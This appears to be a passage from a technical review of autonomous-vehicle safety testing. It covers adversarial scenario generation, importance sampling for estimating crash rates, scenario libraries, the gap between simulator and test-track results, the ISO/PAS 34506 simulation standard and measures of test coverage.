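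A different approach makes the other driver gradually more hostile. *Generating Test Cases for Autonomous Vehicles With Controllable Levels of Difficulty* (Wang, Ma and Lai, 2026) does this for motorway lane changes. The ego vehicle wants to move into a lane where another vehicle is approaching from behind. At each step, that vehicle predicts the effect of several possible accelerations and chooses the one with the highest payoff. It gains points for obstructing the lane change and loses many for a collision.

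A single parameter, aggressiveness, controls the payoff and has a maximum of 50. In one version, it determines how strongly the rear vehicle accelerates or brakes to block the ego vehicle. In the other, it determines how early the blocking starts, where the rear vehicle begins to match the ego vehicle's speed at a distance of 20 metres plus one metre per unit of aggressiveness, or 70 metres at the highest setting. In simulations, greater aggressiveness made successful lane changes rarer and slower.

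This gives a tester a series of tests instead of one extreme test. A drop in the success rate is ambiguous, though, because it can mean either that the autopilot makes more mistakes or that the rear vehicle leaves no safe gap. In the second case, staying in the lane is the correct decision, but it counts as a failure in the ego vehicle's payoff, whereas CCTest would record it as safe caution.

### Why a hard test for one autopilot may be easy for another

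A generator trained against one autopilot fits the traffic to that autopilot's timing. Another autopilot that approaches an intersection at 10 metres per second but sets off half a second later will be 5 metres further back when the dangerous vehicle arrives. If the dangerous vehicle's movements are fixed, it may pass harmlessly in front. LGSVL's accident band at the yield-sign crossing was only about a metre wide, so a small difference in timing can turn an accident into a safe run.

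Tests generated against one driving policy can also make other policies crash. In Ruan and colleagues' left-turn tests, the policy that ScenePilot trained against crashed in 99 per cent of runs, and the two other policies crashed in 83 and 85 per cent. This is an easy case for transfer, since all three policies have the same four inputs and therefore the same blind spots.

In a second experiment, they generated 100 left-turn tests against Carla's built-in autopilot and replayed them with six other driving programs. They did the same with KING, an earlier generator.

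| Driving program | Collisions with ScenePilot's tests | Collisions with KING's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Carla's autopilot (the target) | 11% | 9% |
| AIM-BEV, a neural network given exact positions | 15% | 0% |
| Transfuser | 16% | 4% |
| BehaviorAgent, a rule-based program | 77% | 77% |
| The three simple policies | 57%, 79% and 88% | 20%, 60% and 96% |

The policy that ScenePilot's tests were made for crashed least often in them, while a policy that played no part in generating them crashed in 88 per cent. How good a policy was evidently mattered more than whether the tests were made for it. ScenePilot's advantage over KING is clear for AIM-BEV and Transfuser, but where the difference was only 11 to 9 collisions in 100 runs, it could easily be chance.

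The choice of which runs to keep adds to the problem, because keeping only those most dangerous to one policy may favour scenarios that exploit its particular weaknesses, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge. This is useful to the policy's developer, but it makes a comparison of two autopilots unfair to the one the generator trained against. A tester could instead use drivable-area scenarios, which are generated without either autopilot, or generate the same number of tests against each autopilot and run both on all of them.

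## Lane-change tests weighted by how often each situation occurs

A regulator needs to know how often an autopilot would crash on the road. A list of failures from a sweep or a search doesn't give that number.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware in 14 kinds of simulated situation. Autoware collided in 79 per cent of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 2.6 per cent of runs in which it turned left across oncoming traffic. The left turns would still cause more crashes overall if they occurred on the road more than 31 times as often as the pedestrian crossings.

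The missing number is exposure, which is how often a situation occurs in ordinary traffic. For lane changes,

crash probability = Σ p(x) × c(x)

where x is a test case, p(x) is its exposure as a share of all lane changes, and c(x) is the probability that the autopilot crashes in it. The sum runs over all possible test cases.

### The plain estimate

The simplest way to estimate this sum is to draw n test cases at random, in proportion to how often each occurs on the road, and run them. If m runs end in a crash, the estimate is m / n.

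For a crash probability P, the standard error as a fraction of P is

√((1 − P) / (P × n))

For this to be 10 per cent, n must be about 100 / P. If P is one in a million, the tester needs 100 million runs, which produce about 100 crashes. At a minute each, the runs would take a single computer 190 years.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester runs dangerous test cases more often than they occur on the road and counts each crash for correspondingly less. Let q(x) be the share of tests that use test case x. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

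crash probability = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × c(x)

A tester who draws the test cases x₁ to xₙ according to q can therefore use the estimate

(1 / n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, and w(x) = p(x) / q(x) is the weight of the test case. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a crash can happen.

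Suppose that one lane change in 10,000 leaves a very short gap. An autopilot crashes in 1 per cent of these and never otherwise, so its crash probability is one in a million. If half of the tests have a short gap, each short-gap test has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have a short gap and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10 per cent. Reaching the same precision would take about 100 million runs if short gaps were tested only as often as they occur.

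### Accelerated lane-change tests

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied importance sampling to vehicles that cut in front of an automated car. Ninety-eight specially equipped cars had recorded 403,581 such lane changes in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers used the roughly 173,600 in which the other vehicle was slower, which occurred once every 7.64 miles.

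They described each lane change by the other vehicle's speed, the gap and the time to collision at the moment of crossing the lane marking. They then fitted distributions to 1 / gap and 1 / time to collision, which puts the most dangerous cases in the upper tail. For 1 / gap they chose a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail. For 1 / time to collision they chose an exponential distribution, in which

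share of lane changes above z = e^(−z / λ)

where λ is the mean, which depends on the other vehicle's speed.

If λ is 0.1 per second, for example, the time to collision is below 1 second in one lane change in 22,000. If the tester raises the mean to 0.3, this happens in one test in 28. A crash with a time to collision of exactly 1 second has a weight of 0.0038, the ratio of the two probability densities at that point.

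The ideal q would produce only crashes, all with the same weight, so a single run would give the exact crash probability. But constructing it requires already knowing that probability. Zhao and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method. They simulated 500 lane changes, weighted those that ended in a crash, shifted the distributions towards them and repeated the process with the new distributions.

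The tested car was a simple model with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The table shows how many miles it took to estimate each rate to within 20 per cent at 80 per cent confidence. A conflict means the car came within about 9 metres of the other vehicle's rear bumper.

| Event | Ordinary driving | Accelerated tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 miles | 16.4 miles | 2,770 |
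| Crash | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million miles | 2,530 miles | 18,600 |

Much of this speed-up comes from skipping the driving between lane changes, which a plain simulation can also skip. For conflicts, the accelerated method needed 364 simulated lane changes and the plain one needed 5,900, only 16 times as many. The rest of the speed-up comes from counting each ordinary lane change as 7.64 miles of driving, while an accelerated test covers about 70 metres.

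Importance sampling saves more tests when the event is rarer. For crashes, the plain method needed 47.1 million miles, or about 6.2 million lane changes. If the crash tests were as short as the conflict tests, importance sampling needed about 89,000 of them, so the plain method needed about 70 times as many.

### Scenario libraries

Zhao and colleagues tuned the tests to one car by running it repeatedly. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, choose the tests before running the car at all. They use a surrogate vehicle, a simple model of how a typical vehicle drives, and calculate

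criticality = probability that the surrogate vehicle crashes in x × p(x)

A scenario's criticality depends on both how dangerous it is and how often it occurs. A meteor strike, for example, is extremely dangerous but so rare that testing it would reveal almost nothing about a vehicle's safety on the road. Scenarios whose criticality exceeds a threshold go into a library. Most tests come from the library, sampled in proportion to criticality. A small share is sampled uniformly from the scenarios outside it, in case the tested vehicle has weaknesses that the surrogate model lacks. Because every scenario has some chance of selection, the weighted estimate is unbiased.

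Feng and colleagues' *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) tests this on cut-ins and on a motorway exit. In the cut-in example, the only parameters are the gap and the speed difference. At the exit, the ego vehicle travels at 30 metres per second and has 200 metres to move into the right-hand lane, where two other vehicles are driving. Missing the exit counts as a failure.

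| | Cut-in | Motorway exit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible scenarios | 3,420 | 1.64 million |
| Scenarios in the library | 184 | 1,895 |
| Tests needed with the library | 51 | 2,600 |
| Tests needed with natural frequencies | 96,300 | 660,000 |

If the vehicle always behaves the same way in the same cut-in test, a tester can run all 3,420 scenarios once, weight each result by its exposure and add them up to get the exact crash probability for that grid. Compared with this full sweep, the library reduces the number of tests by a factor of 67, not the reported 1,888. A sweep is much less attractive with 1.64 million scenarios.

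### From single manoeuvres to whole traffic

A library becomes impractical when the other vehicle makes a new decision every second. In Feng and colleagues' third example, a car in front chooses among 31 accelerations 30 times, which gives 31³⁰ possible sequences. Instead, they used reinforcement learning to estimate how critical each acceleration is in each situation. This left only about 1.4 million values to learn, and training took about 20 minutes.

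*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* showed in 2021 that the same approach works for a whole traffic environment. The surrounding vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at critical moments the program makes one of them more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre. The weight of the run is the product of the ratios of natural to adjusted probability at all these moments. If a dangerous lane change has a natural probability of one in 10,000 and the program raises it to one in 10, a run that contains it gets a weight of about 0.001. In 2023 the same research group introduced dense reinforcement learning, which speeds up training by removing uneventful moments from the data.

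Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in this kind of traffic in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site with traffic lights and roundabouts. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times that of human drivers in Michigan.

At that rate, a tester would see 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. For an autopilot as safe as a human driver, seeing 100 crashes would take about 33 million miles.

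The estimate covers only Autoware's decisions, because the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles instead of sensor data. The estimate includes crashes that other drivers caused. In several of them, Autoware had priority in a roundabout and did not slow down for a vehicle that failed to yield. Running a reference driver through the same traffic would show how many of these crashes were avoidable.

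### Errors in the traffic model

Every weight contains p(x), so errors in the traffic model also affect the estimated crash rate. If the model in the earlier example assumes that short gaps occur in one lane change out of 10,000, but they occur in two, the true crash probability is twice the estimate. The calculated standard error is still 10 per cent, and the mistake can't be found by doing more runs.

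Exposure is hardest to estimate for the rarest situations. A lane change that occurs once in a million will probably not appear among 173,600 recorded ones, so its estimated exposure depends entirely on the fitted curve. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted 1 / time to collision almost equally well, and chose the exponential for simplicity. But the tails of the two distributions can differ a lot. With a mean of 0.1 per second, the exponential distribution puts 4.5 lane changes in 100,000 below a time to collision of 1 second, while a Pareto distribution with the same mean and a shape parameter of 0.1 puts 57 in 100,000 there.

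One remedy is a more flexible curve. *Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Deep-Learning-Based Heterogeneous Driver Models* mentions a piecewise model by Huang and colleagues that fits the tails more accurately. Such a model helps only if the recordings contain some dangerous cases.

Crash records can fill part of the gap. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu et al., 2026) simulates drivers who make human errors, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while, and adjusts how often each type of error occurs until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. The finished model produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on Michigan's roads.

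That agreement partly results from tuning the model to crash statistics. It also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses crash records more directly. Its program looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

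### Failure regions that the tests miss

Suppose the autopilot in the earlier example has a second fault that causes a crash in one in a million lane changes with an ordinary gap. Its true crash probability is then about two in a million. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 tests have an ordinary gap, so there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them ends in a crash. The tester then reports one in a million, with a standard error of 10 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a single crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimate is therefore correct when averaged over many repeats of the 20,000 tests, but a single repeat almost always gives about half the true probability.

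*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows this effect in an artificial problem with two failure regions. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one. Its estimates were about 50 per cent too low, even though the relative error calculated from the runs was mostly below 5 per cent.

They address this by calculating an upper and a lower bound on the crash probability. For the upper bound, a neural network learns from test results where the failures lie. The program then enlarges the predicted failure region until it includes every test case that the results do not show to be safe. Importance sampling gives the probability of this larger region, which the true crash probability should not exceed.

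Arief and colleagues decide which untested cases are safe by assuming that any case less extreme than a safe test is also safe. This is essentially the rationality assumption, which five of the eight autopilots in Li and colleagues' experiments violated. For such autopilots, the upper bound is not guaranteed to hold, although it may still be more reliable than a single estimate.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that a tester can ignore regions that are much less probable than the main one. If a second region contributes a thousandth as many crashes as the main one, missing it changes the estimate by only 0.1 per cent. But with an unfamiliar autopilot, the tester cannot easily know that an undiscovered region is that improbable.

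### Libraries that suit one vehicle better than another

A library works best if the tested vehicle tends to crash in the same scenarios as the surrogate. Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate would have no random error if the two vehicles' crash probabilities were exactly proportional and no crashes were possible outside the library. Their speed-ups range from 255 to 375,000, which they attribute mainly to differences between the vehicles.

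In the cut-in example, 5 per cent of the 51 tests, or two or three, come from the 3,236 scenarios outside the library. If the tested vehicle had a fault in just one of these scenarios, the chance of finding it would be less than one in 1,000.

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) therefore adapts the library to the vehicle during testing. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) combines several surrogate vehicles and adjusts how much each one counts. Two autopilots may then face quite different tests, but they can still be compared fairly because the weights relate both sets of results to the same traffic, a correction that a plain count of failures lacks.

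Adapting a library takes many runs, which is a problem when each one is expensive. When only a few tests are possible, *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) selects a fixed set of scenarios that minimizes the largest possible error of the estimate. The selection still relies on surrogate vehicles, so the accuracy of the error limit depends on how closely they resemble the car under test.

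## From simulator to test track

Almost every failure described so far happened in a simulator. A real vehicle may react slightly later or brake slightly less strongly than its simulated copy, and near the boundary between passing and failing, a difference that small is enough to change the result.

Researchers call the difference between a simulated run and its real counterpart the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and distinguishes two kinds of error. The simulator gives false confidence if an autopilot passes a test there but fails it in reality, and a false alarm if the autopilot fails only in the simulator.

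### How far a small delay moves the boundary

Suppose a braking command takes 0.2 seconds longer to reach the brakes in a real car running Apollo than it does in the simulator. At 15 metres per second, the car travels another 3 metres before it starts to slow down, so its stopping distance grows from 31.7 to 34.7 metres. If Apollo issues the command 31.7 metres before a merging point, the car stops 3 metres past that point, in the path of the arriving vehicle. That difference is more than twice the width of LGSVL's accident band at the yield-sign crossing, which was at most 1.2 metres.

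Other differences have effects of a similar size:

| Difference from the simulator | Effect |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle pulls away 0.2 s later | An arriving vehicle at 80 km/h is 4.4 m closer |
| The tyres allow braking at 5 m/s² instead of 6 | Stopping from 15 m/s at a constant rate takes 3.8 m more |
| The sensors underestimate the arriving vehicle's speed by 1 m/s | Over a crossing that takes 3.2 s, the autopilot expects 3.2 m too much room |
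| The arriving vehicle starts 0.1 s early | At 80 km/h, it is 2.2 m closer |

Tyre grip matters only on a slippery road, because Apollo never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared. Tyres can brake that hard if the friction coefficient is above about 0.61, and Liu and colleagues assume 0.72 for a dry road.

A fixed delay moves the boundary by about the same amount in every run. Sensor noise and the other vehicle's timing vary between runs, so they turn a sharp boundary into a zone where the same scenario sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Repeated runs showed such a zone for InterFuser.

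Either effect can mislead a tester who repeats a single simulated accident on a track. If LGSVL's accident band moved by 2 metres, a track test at 42.5 metres would end without a collision. The tester might dismiss the accident as a false alarm, even though the autopilot would still crash at a slightly different distance.

Delays and braking rates are at least easy to measure. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners find some effects costly or difficult to reproduce, including lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour. They also think the realism a simulator needs depends on its purpose.

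### An early experiment with a pedestrian dummy

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) directly compared simulator and track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They built a detailed copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, in the LGSVL simulator. The Apollo 3.5 autopilot drove the car in the simulator and a real Lincoln MKZ, equipped with lidar and cameras, on the track.

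In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road at 1 metre per second, hesitates and then walks on. Three parameters vary: when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The car breaks the safety rule if its centre comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's.

Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 randomly chosen test cases, and about 2 per cent broke the rule. From these results they picked seven cases for the track:

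- two unsafe cases, which broke the rule in simulation
- three marginal cases, which kept it but had parameter values close to those of unsafe cases
- two safe cases, whose neighbours were safe too

They ran each case two to five times on the track, for a total of 23 runs. The table gives the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian.

| Test case | Simulation | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
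|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

The track results matched the simulation in 5 of 8 runs of the unsafe cases (62.5 per cent) and in 14 of 15 runs of the others (93.3 per cent). In one run of the unsafe cases, the car hit the dummy. If the simulated and track results were unrelated and the runs were independent, agreement this strong would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

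The simulation also saved a lot of track time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half a day for about 25 runs. If random cases had led to violations at the same 2 per cent rate on the track, finding five violations would have taken about 250 runs, or ten half-days.

The agreement rates are very uncertain. Five out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24 to 91 per cent. The simulator and track also agreed less well on distances than on verdicts. In one run of a supposedly safe case, the car came within 2.8 metres of the pedestrian, only 0.3 metres from breaking the rule. The one case of false confidence was a marginal test, where a small difference between simulator and track is most likely to matter.

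### Where the differences came from

Part of the variation came from the track equipment. The platform that pulled the dummy could not start automatically at a chosen distance or time, so somebody started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the platform by hand at the end of it. A timing error of 0.3 seconds shifts a pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second by only 0.3 metres, but it would shift a vehicle arriving at 80 km/h by 6.7 metres. Triggering by hand would therefore be too imprecise for finding a narrow accident band at a merge.

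To separate such errors from faults in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues worked out the pedestrian's actual movements in four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation between two paths and counts a metre and a second equally. Two paths that are identical except that one runs a second late have a distance of 1.

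The average distance between track and simulation ranged from 5.1 to 10.9, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 between identical simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. Apollo also ran on different computers in the two settings, which can change its timing. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

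They also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They attributed the other four to Apollo's planning, which alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. A simulator that gives the autopilot exact positions could reveal planning faults like these, but would miss the failure to detect the dummy.

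This is an early result. It covers one right turn and a January 2019 version of Apollo, and the other road user was a pedestrian instead of a vehicle with priority. Each verdict also comes from a single simulated run, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in Apollo's behavior from run to run.

### Real cars with robotic and virtual traffic

Newer equipment largely solves the triggering problem. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, Liu and colleagues used low robotic platforms that carry a dummy car or child. A test car can drive over the platforms without damaging them. Each platform adjusts its movement to the test car's measured position, so the distance and speed are right when the encounter begins.

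The researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software. The Tesla approached at about 20 miles per hour (32 km/h) while the dummy car turned left across its path or the dummy child stepped into the road. It passed all ten test cases, five of each kind. If the cases were equally difficult, ten passes would still be compatible with an accident probability of up to 31 per cent.

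The test cases ranged from low to high risk, and the researchers left out those that would have required braking harder than 7.06 metres per second squared. The ten passes therefore show that the Tesla could handle some solvable tests on a real road. They do not measure the reality gap, because the researchers ran only Autoware in the simulated versions, where it collided in 56 per cent of the runs with a left-turning car.

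Autoware then drove a real Lincoln MKZ around the otherwise empty track. A computer synchronized simulated vehicles with the Lincoln and the real traffic lights, and sent the simulated vehicles' exact positions to Autoware. In one test, a simulated car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still "collided" with it. Liu and colleagues describe the crashes over several laps as consistent with those in simulation, but do not compare them case by case.

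This set-up includes the real car's brakes, tyres and delays but leaves out errors in detecting other vehicles. The platform can also insert virtual vehicles into the car's camera images, which would test detection too, though only on artificial images of those vehicles.

Mixed reality would suit a search for the boundary at a merge, because the tester can place a virtual arriving vehicle precisely and a collision with it hurts nobody. Finding one change in the verdict with a 40-metre grid and interval refinement takes 15 runs. Runs at GoMentum took 10 to 15 minutes each, so the search would take about three hours, or about 16 if each run were done five times. Comparing the result with the same search in simulation would show how far the boundary shifts between simulator and track. Neither Fremont and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues did this.

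Such comparisons seem to be rare. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 28 put a real car on the road in simulated surroundings and 21 used mixed reality, but only 8 reported pass or fail rates or how often a driver had to take over. Most of the others used other measures, such as how accurately a program detects objects in simulated images. More realistic images may not change how the car behaves, but a small timing error can change whether it passes the test when it is close to the point where it has to brake.

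### What the ISO standard asks for

Regulators now have a common method for judging simulators, ISO/PAS 34506. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it on 7 October 2026, according to the catalogue of Serbia's national standards body (2026), and the public announcement followed in November. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard.

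The document sets out how to assess a virtual test environment, the whole set-up used to run simulated tests. It covers open-loop tests, in which the autopilot's decisions do not affect what happens next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. During drafting, ISO said the method could extend to set-ups that connect real hardware or a whole vehicle to a simulation, such as the one at Mcity.

According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the assessment has three levels: how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The results can support the evidence of credible simulation needed under UN Regulation No. 185, but they do not replace the regulation's own requirements.

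The standard builds on several years of comparing simulations with track tests. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* (Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in which researchers chose safety measures for comparing simulated and real results, tried the comparison at Transport Canada's test centre, and drew up a procedure for approving simulators. Two of them later led the work on the standard.

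ISO's summary of the scope gives no figure for how closely simulated and real results must agree. A tolerance of 10 per cent, for example, would allow an error of 3.2 metres on Apollo's stopping distance of 31.7 metres, which is more than twice the width of LGSVL's accident band.

The standard also doesn't cover assessing individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics. This matters because errors in two models can cancel out. Suppose a real car reacts after 0.2 seconds and then brakes at a constant 6 metres per second squared, while the simulated car reacts instantly but brakes at only 5.17. Both need 21.75 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so comparing stopping distances at that speed would not reveal the errors. At 25 metres per second, however, the simulated car needs 3.3 metres more than the real one, which could cause false alarms, and at 5 metres per second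 it needs 0.7 metres less, which could give false confidence.

Comparing simulated and real runs at several speeds would reveal this error. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of these paired runs, with separate counts for false alarms and false confidence, and with routine tests distinguished from those close to the boundary. For a single test case that is safe in simulation, 59 track runs without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the real car fails less than 5 per cent of the time. At GoMentum's pace, those runs would take between two and three half-days.

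No manufacturer could do this for every simulated test. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving a verdict open if a plausible difference between simulator and reality could reverse it. For example, if the braking delay is uncertain by 0.2 seconds, a simulated car that stops from 15 metres per second with less than 3 metres to spare would neither pass nor fail until somebody measured the delay or repeated the test on a track.

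## How much of a road layout the tests cover

Even in a perfect simulator, testers learn only about the situations they run. At a single yield-sign crossing there are unlimited possible situations, and each test-generation method selects different ones.

| Method | What the tester varies | Where the boundary comes from | What the other vehicles do | What the method delivers | What it cannot show |
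|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCTest with interval refinement | Distances and starting speed | Calculated critical values, then halving where the verdict changes | Arriving vehicle runs the same autopilot, front vehicle stands still | The distances at which an autopilot fails | How often these failures happen on the road |
| CCTest with repeated runs | The same, with five runs each | A range of distances with mixed verdicts | The same | A rough accident probability for each distance | Rare failures |
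| Reference driver (UN Regulation No. 157) | Speeds, gap and sideways movement | Whether a model driver avoids the crash | One vehicle cuts in | A ruling on which crashes were preventable | Whether a faster reaction would have helped |
| Search with a learned model | Several parameters at once | The model's prediction | They follow the chosen parameters | An estimated boundary from a fraction of the runs | Failures far from any tested point |
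| Drivable-area optimisation | Starting positions and movements | A target for the room that remains | They follow altered paths | Hard tests for comparing autopilots | Where a particular autopilot fails |
| ScenePilot | Movements at every time step | A feasibility score | They try to cause avoidable collisions | Weaknesses of one driving policy | A fair ranking of several autopilots |
| Importance sampling | How often each test case occurs | None needed | They mostly drive like people | An estimated crash rate | Errors in the traffic model |
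| Track tests | A few selected cases | Earlier simulations | Dummies or virtual vehicles | A check on the simulator | The whole boundary |

A regulator cannot learn directly from any of these methods how much of the possible traffic at a junction the tests have covered. Coverage is supposed to measure this, but testers calculate it in several ways that can give very different results.

### Measuring the coverage of one crossing

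Li and colleagues tested LGSVL's yield-sign crossing from 10 metres per second on a coarse grid and then refined the results. The coarse grid combines nine arriving distances with nine front distances, at 40-metre spacing, for 81 runs.

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of grid cells that contain a test. It depends almost entirely on the step size, which the tester chooses. The 81 runs cover the whole grid with 40-metre steps, but only 81 of 103,041 cells, or 0.08 per cent, with 1-metre steps.

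A grid also grows quickly with each new parameter, so many testers only check combinations of two values at a time. In pairwise testing, any two values of different parameters must occur together in at least one test. Suppose a tester uses two arriving distances, two front distances and two starting speeds. These give eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include all twelve pairs:

| Test | Arriving distance | Front distance | Starting speed |
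|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 20 m | 0 m/s |
| 2 | 40 m | 80 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 | 120 m | 20 m | 10 m/s |
| 4 | 120 m | 80 m | 0 m/s |

Two tests, such as 40/20/0 and 120/80/10, are enough to use every value once. They cover 100 per cent of the values, 50 per cent of the pairs and 25 per cent of the combinations.

Pairwise tests can miss a failure that depends on three values. Suppose an autopilot waiting at the yield sign pulls out whenever the road beyond the crossing is clear, even if the arriving vehicle is close. It fails at 40/80/0, which is not among the four tests. Apollo's eight merge accidents also depended on three values: a standing start, an arriving distance of 90 metres and a front distance of at least 90 metres.

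Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Research on methods for constructing typical safety test scenarios in autonomous driving*, cite an earlier estimate that testing pairs of parameter values reveals about 70 per cent of a system's defects, and testing combinations of three reveals up to 90 per cent. They did not check these figures on an autopilot. For cut-ins, they varied eight parameters, including the weather, the gap and the vehicles' relative speed. The value ranges they list give 1.58 million combinations, which they reduced to 8,800 by testing combinations of three for the most important parameters and pairs for the rest.

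They then kept the 2,510 most dangerous scenarios, sorted them into six groups and chose one typical test from each. Six tests cannot include all ten listed weather conditions, so the final set no longer has pairwise coverage.

Another measure, used in Zhou's crash-derived search, is the share of known failures that a set of tests finds. It does not account for failures that nobody has found yet. The coarse grid in that search finds about a fifth of the defects known from the refined results, and none of the accidents.

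A tester can also measure coverage by adding up the exposure of the tested situations, which is how often they occur. Suppose no vehicle is within 100 metres in 90 per cent of approaches to the crossing. If one test with an arriving vehicle at 200 metres represents all of these approaches, it covers 90 per cent of the exposure but misses LGSVL's accidents at about 42.5 metres.

Finally, the tester can count road layouts. All 81 runs take place at one crossing with one speed limit, and they cover one of the four manoeuvres that Li and colleagues tested.

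| What the tester counts | Covered by the 81 runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Values of each distance, in 40-metre steps | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Combinations of both distances, in 40-metre steps | 81 of 81 | 100% |
| The same, for all four starting speeds | 81 of 324 | 25% |
| Combinations of both distances, in 1-metre steps | 81 of 103,041 | 0.08% |
| Known defects | 20 of 94 | 21% |
| Known accidents | 0 of 10 | 0% |
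| Manoeuvres | 1 of 4 | 25% |

Li and colleagues (2024) say that two test sets with the same coverage should give similar results. A 40-metre grid does not meet this requirement. If the arriving distances start at 2.5 metres instead of zero, the spacing stays the same, but the grid now includes 42.5 metres, where the two vehicles collide.

Chandra Shekar and Arab, who reported 100 per cent coverage for their pedestrian and cyclist tests, also report testing 87 per cent of the combinations they had identified as critical. The second figure is more informative than a count of single values, but it depends on how they decided which combinations were critical, and a fault in an apparently harmless combination does not affect it.

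### Coverage of operating conditions

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather conditions and times of day that its manufacturer designed it for. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the extent to which a data set includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in this domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation and recommends that tests cover all the essential scenarios instead, although someone must still decide which scenarios are essential.

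*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes between coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements. One test at a yield sign, for example, may be enough to cover the requirement to give way, even though it examines only one of the situations in which the vehicle must do so.

Some recent measures combine several kinds of coverage into one score. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates scenario generators on six aspects, including road types, the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, and the complexity of the road layout. It scores each aspect from 0.1 to 1 and multiplies the average by 100. A generator that gets the minimum for pedestrians and cyclists but full marks on everything else still scores 85.

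*WM-Cov* (2026) includes pairs in its score because failures often come from an interaction between the surroundings and the vehicles' behaviour:

coverage = α × coverage of single values + (1 − α) × coverage of pairs

With α at 0.5, the two-test example at the yield sign would score 75 per cent. A tester can raise the score to 100 per cent without running another test by setting α to 1, so a report should also give the separate figures.

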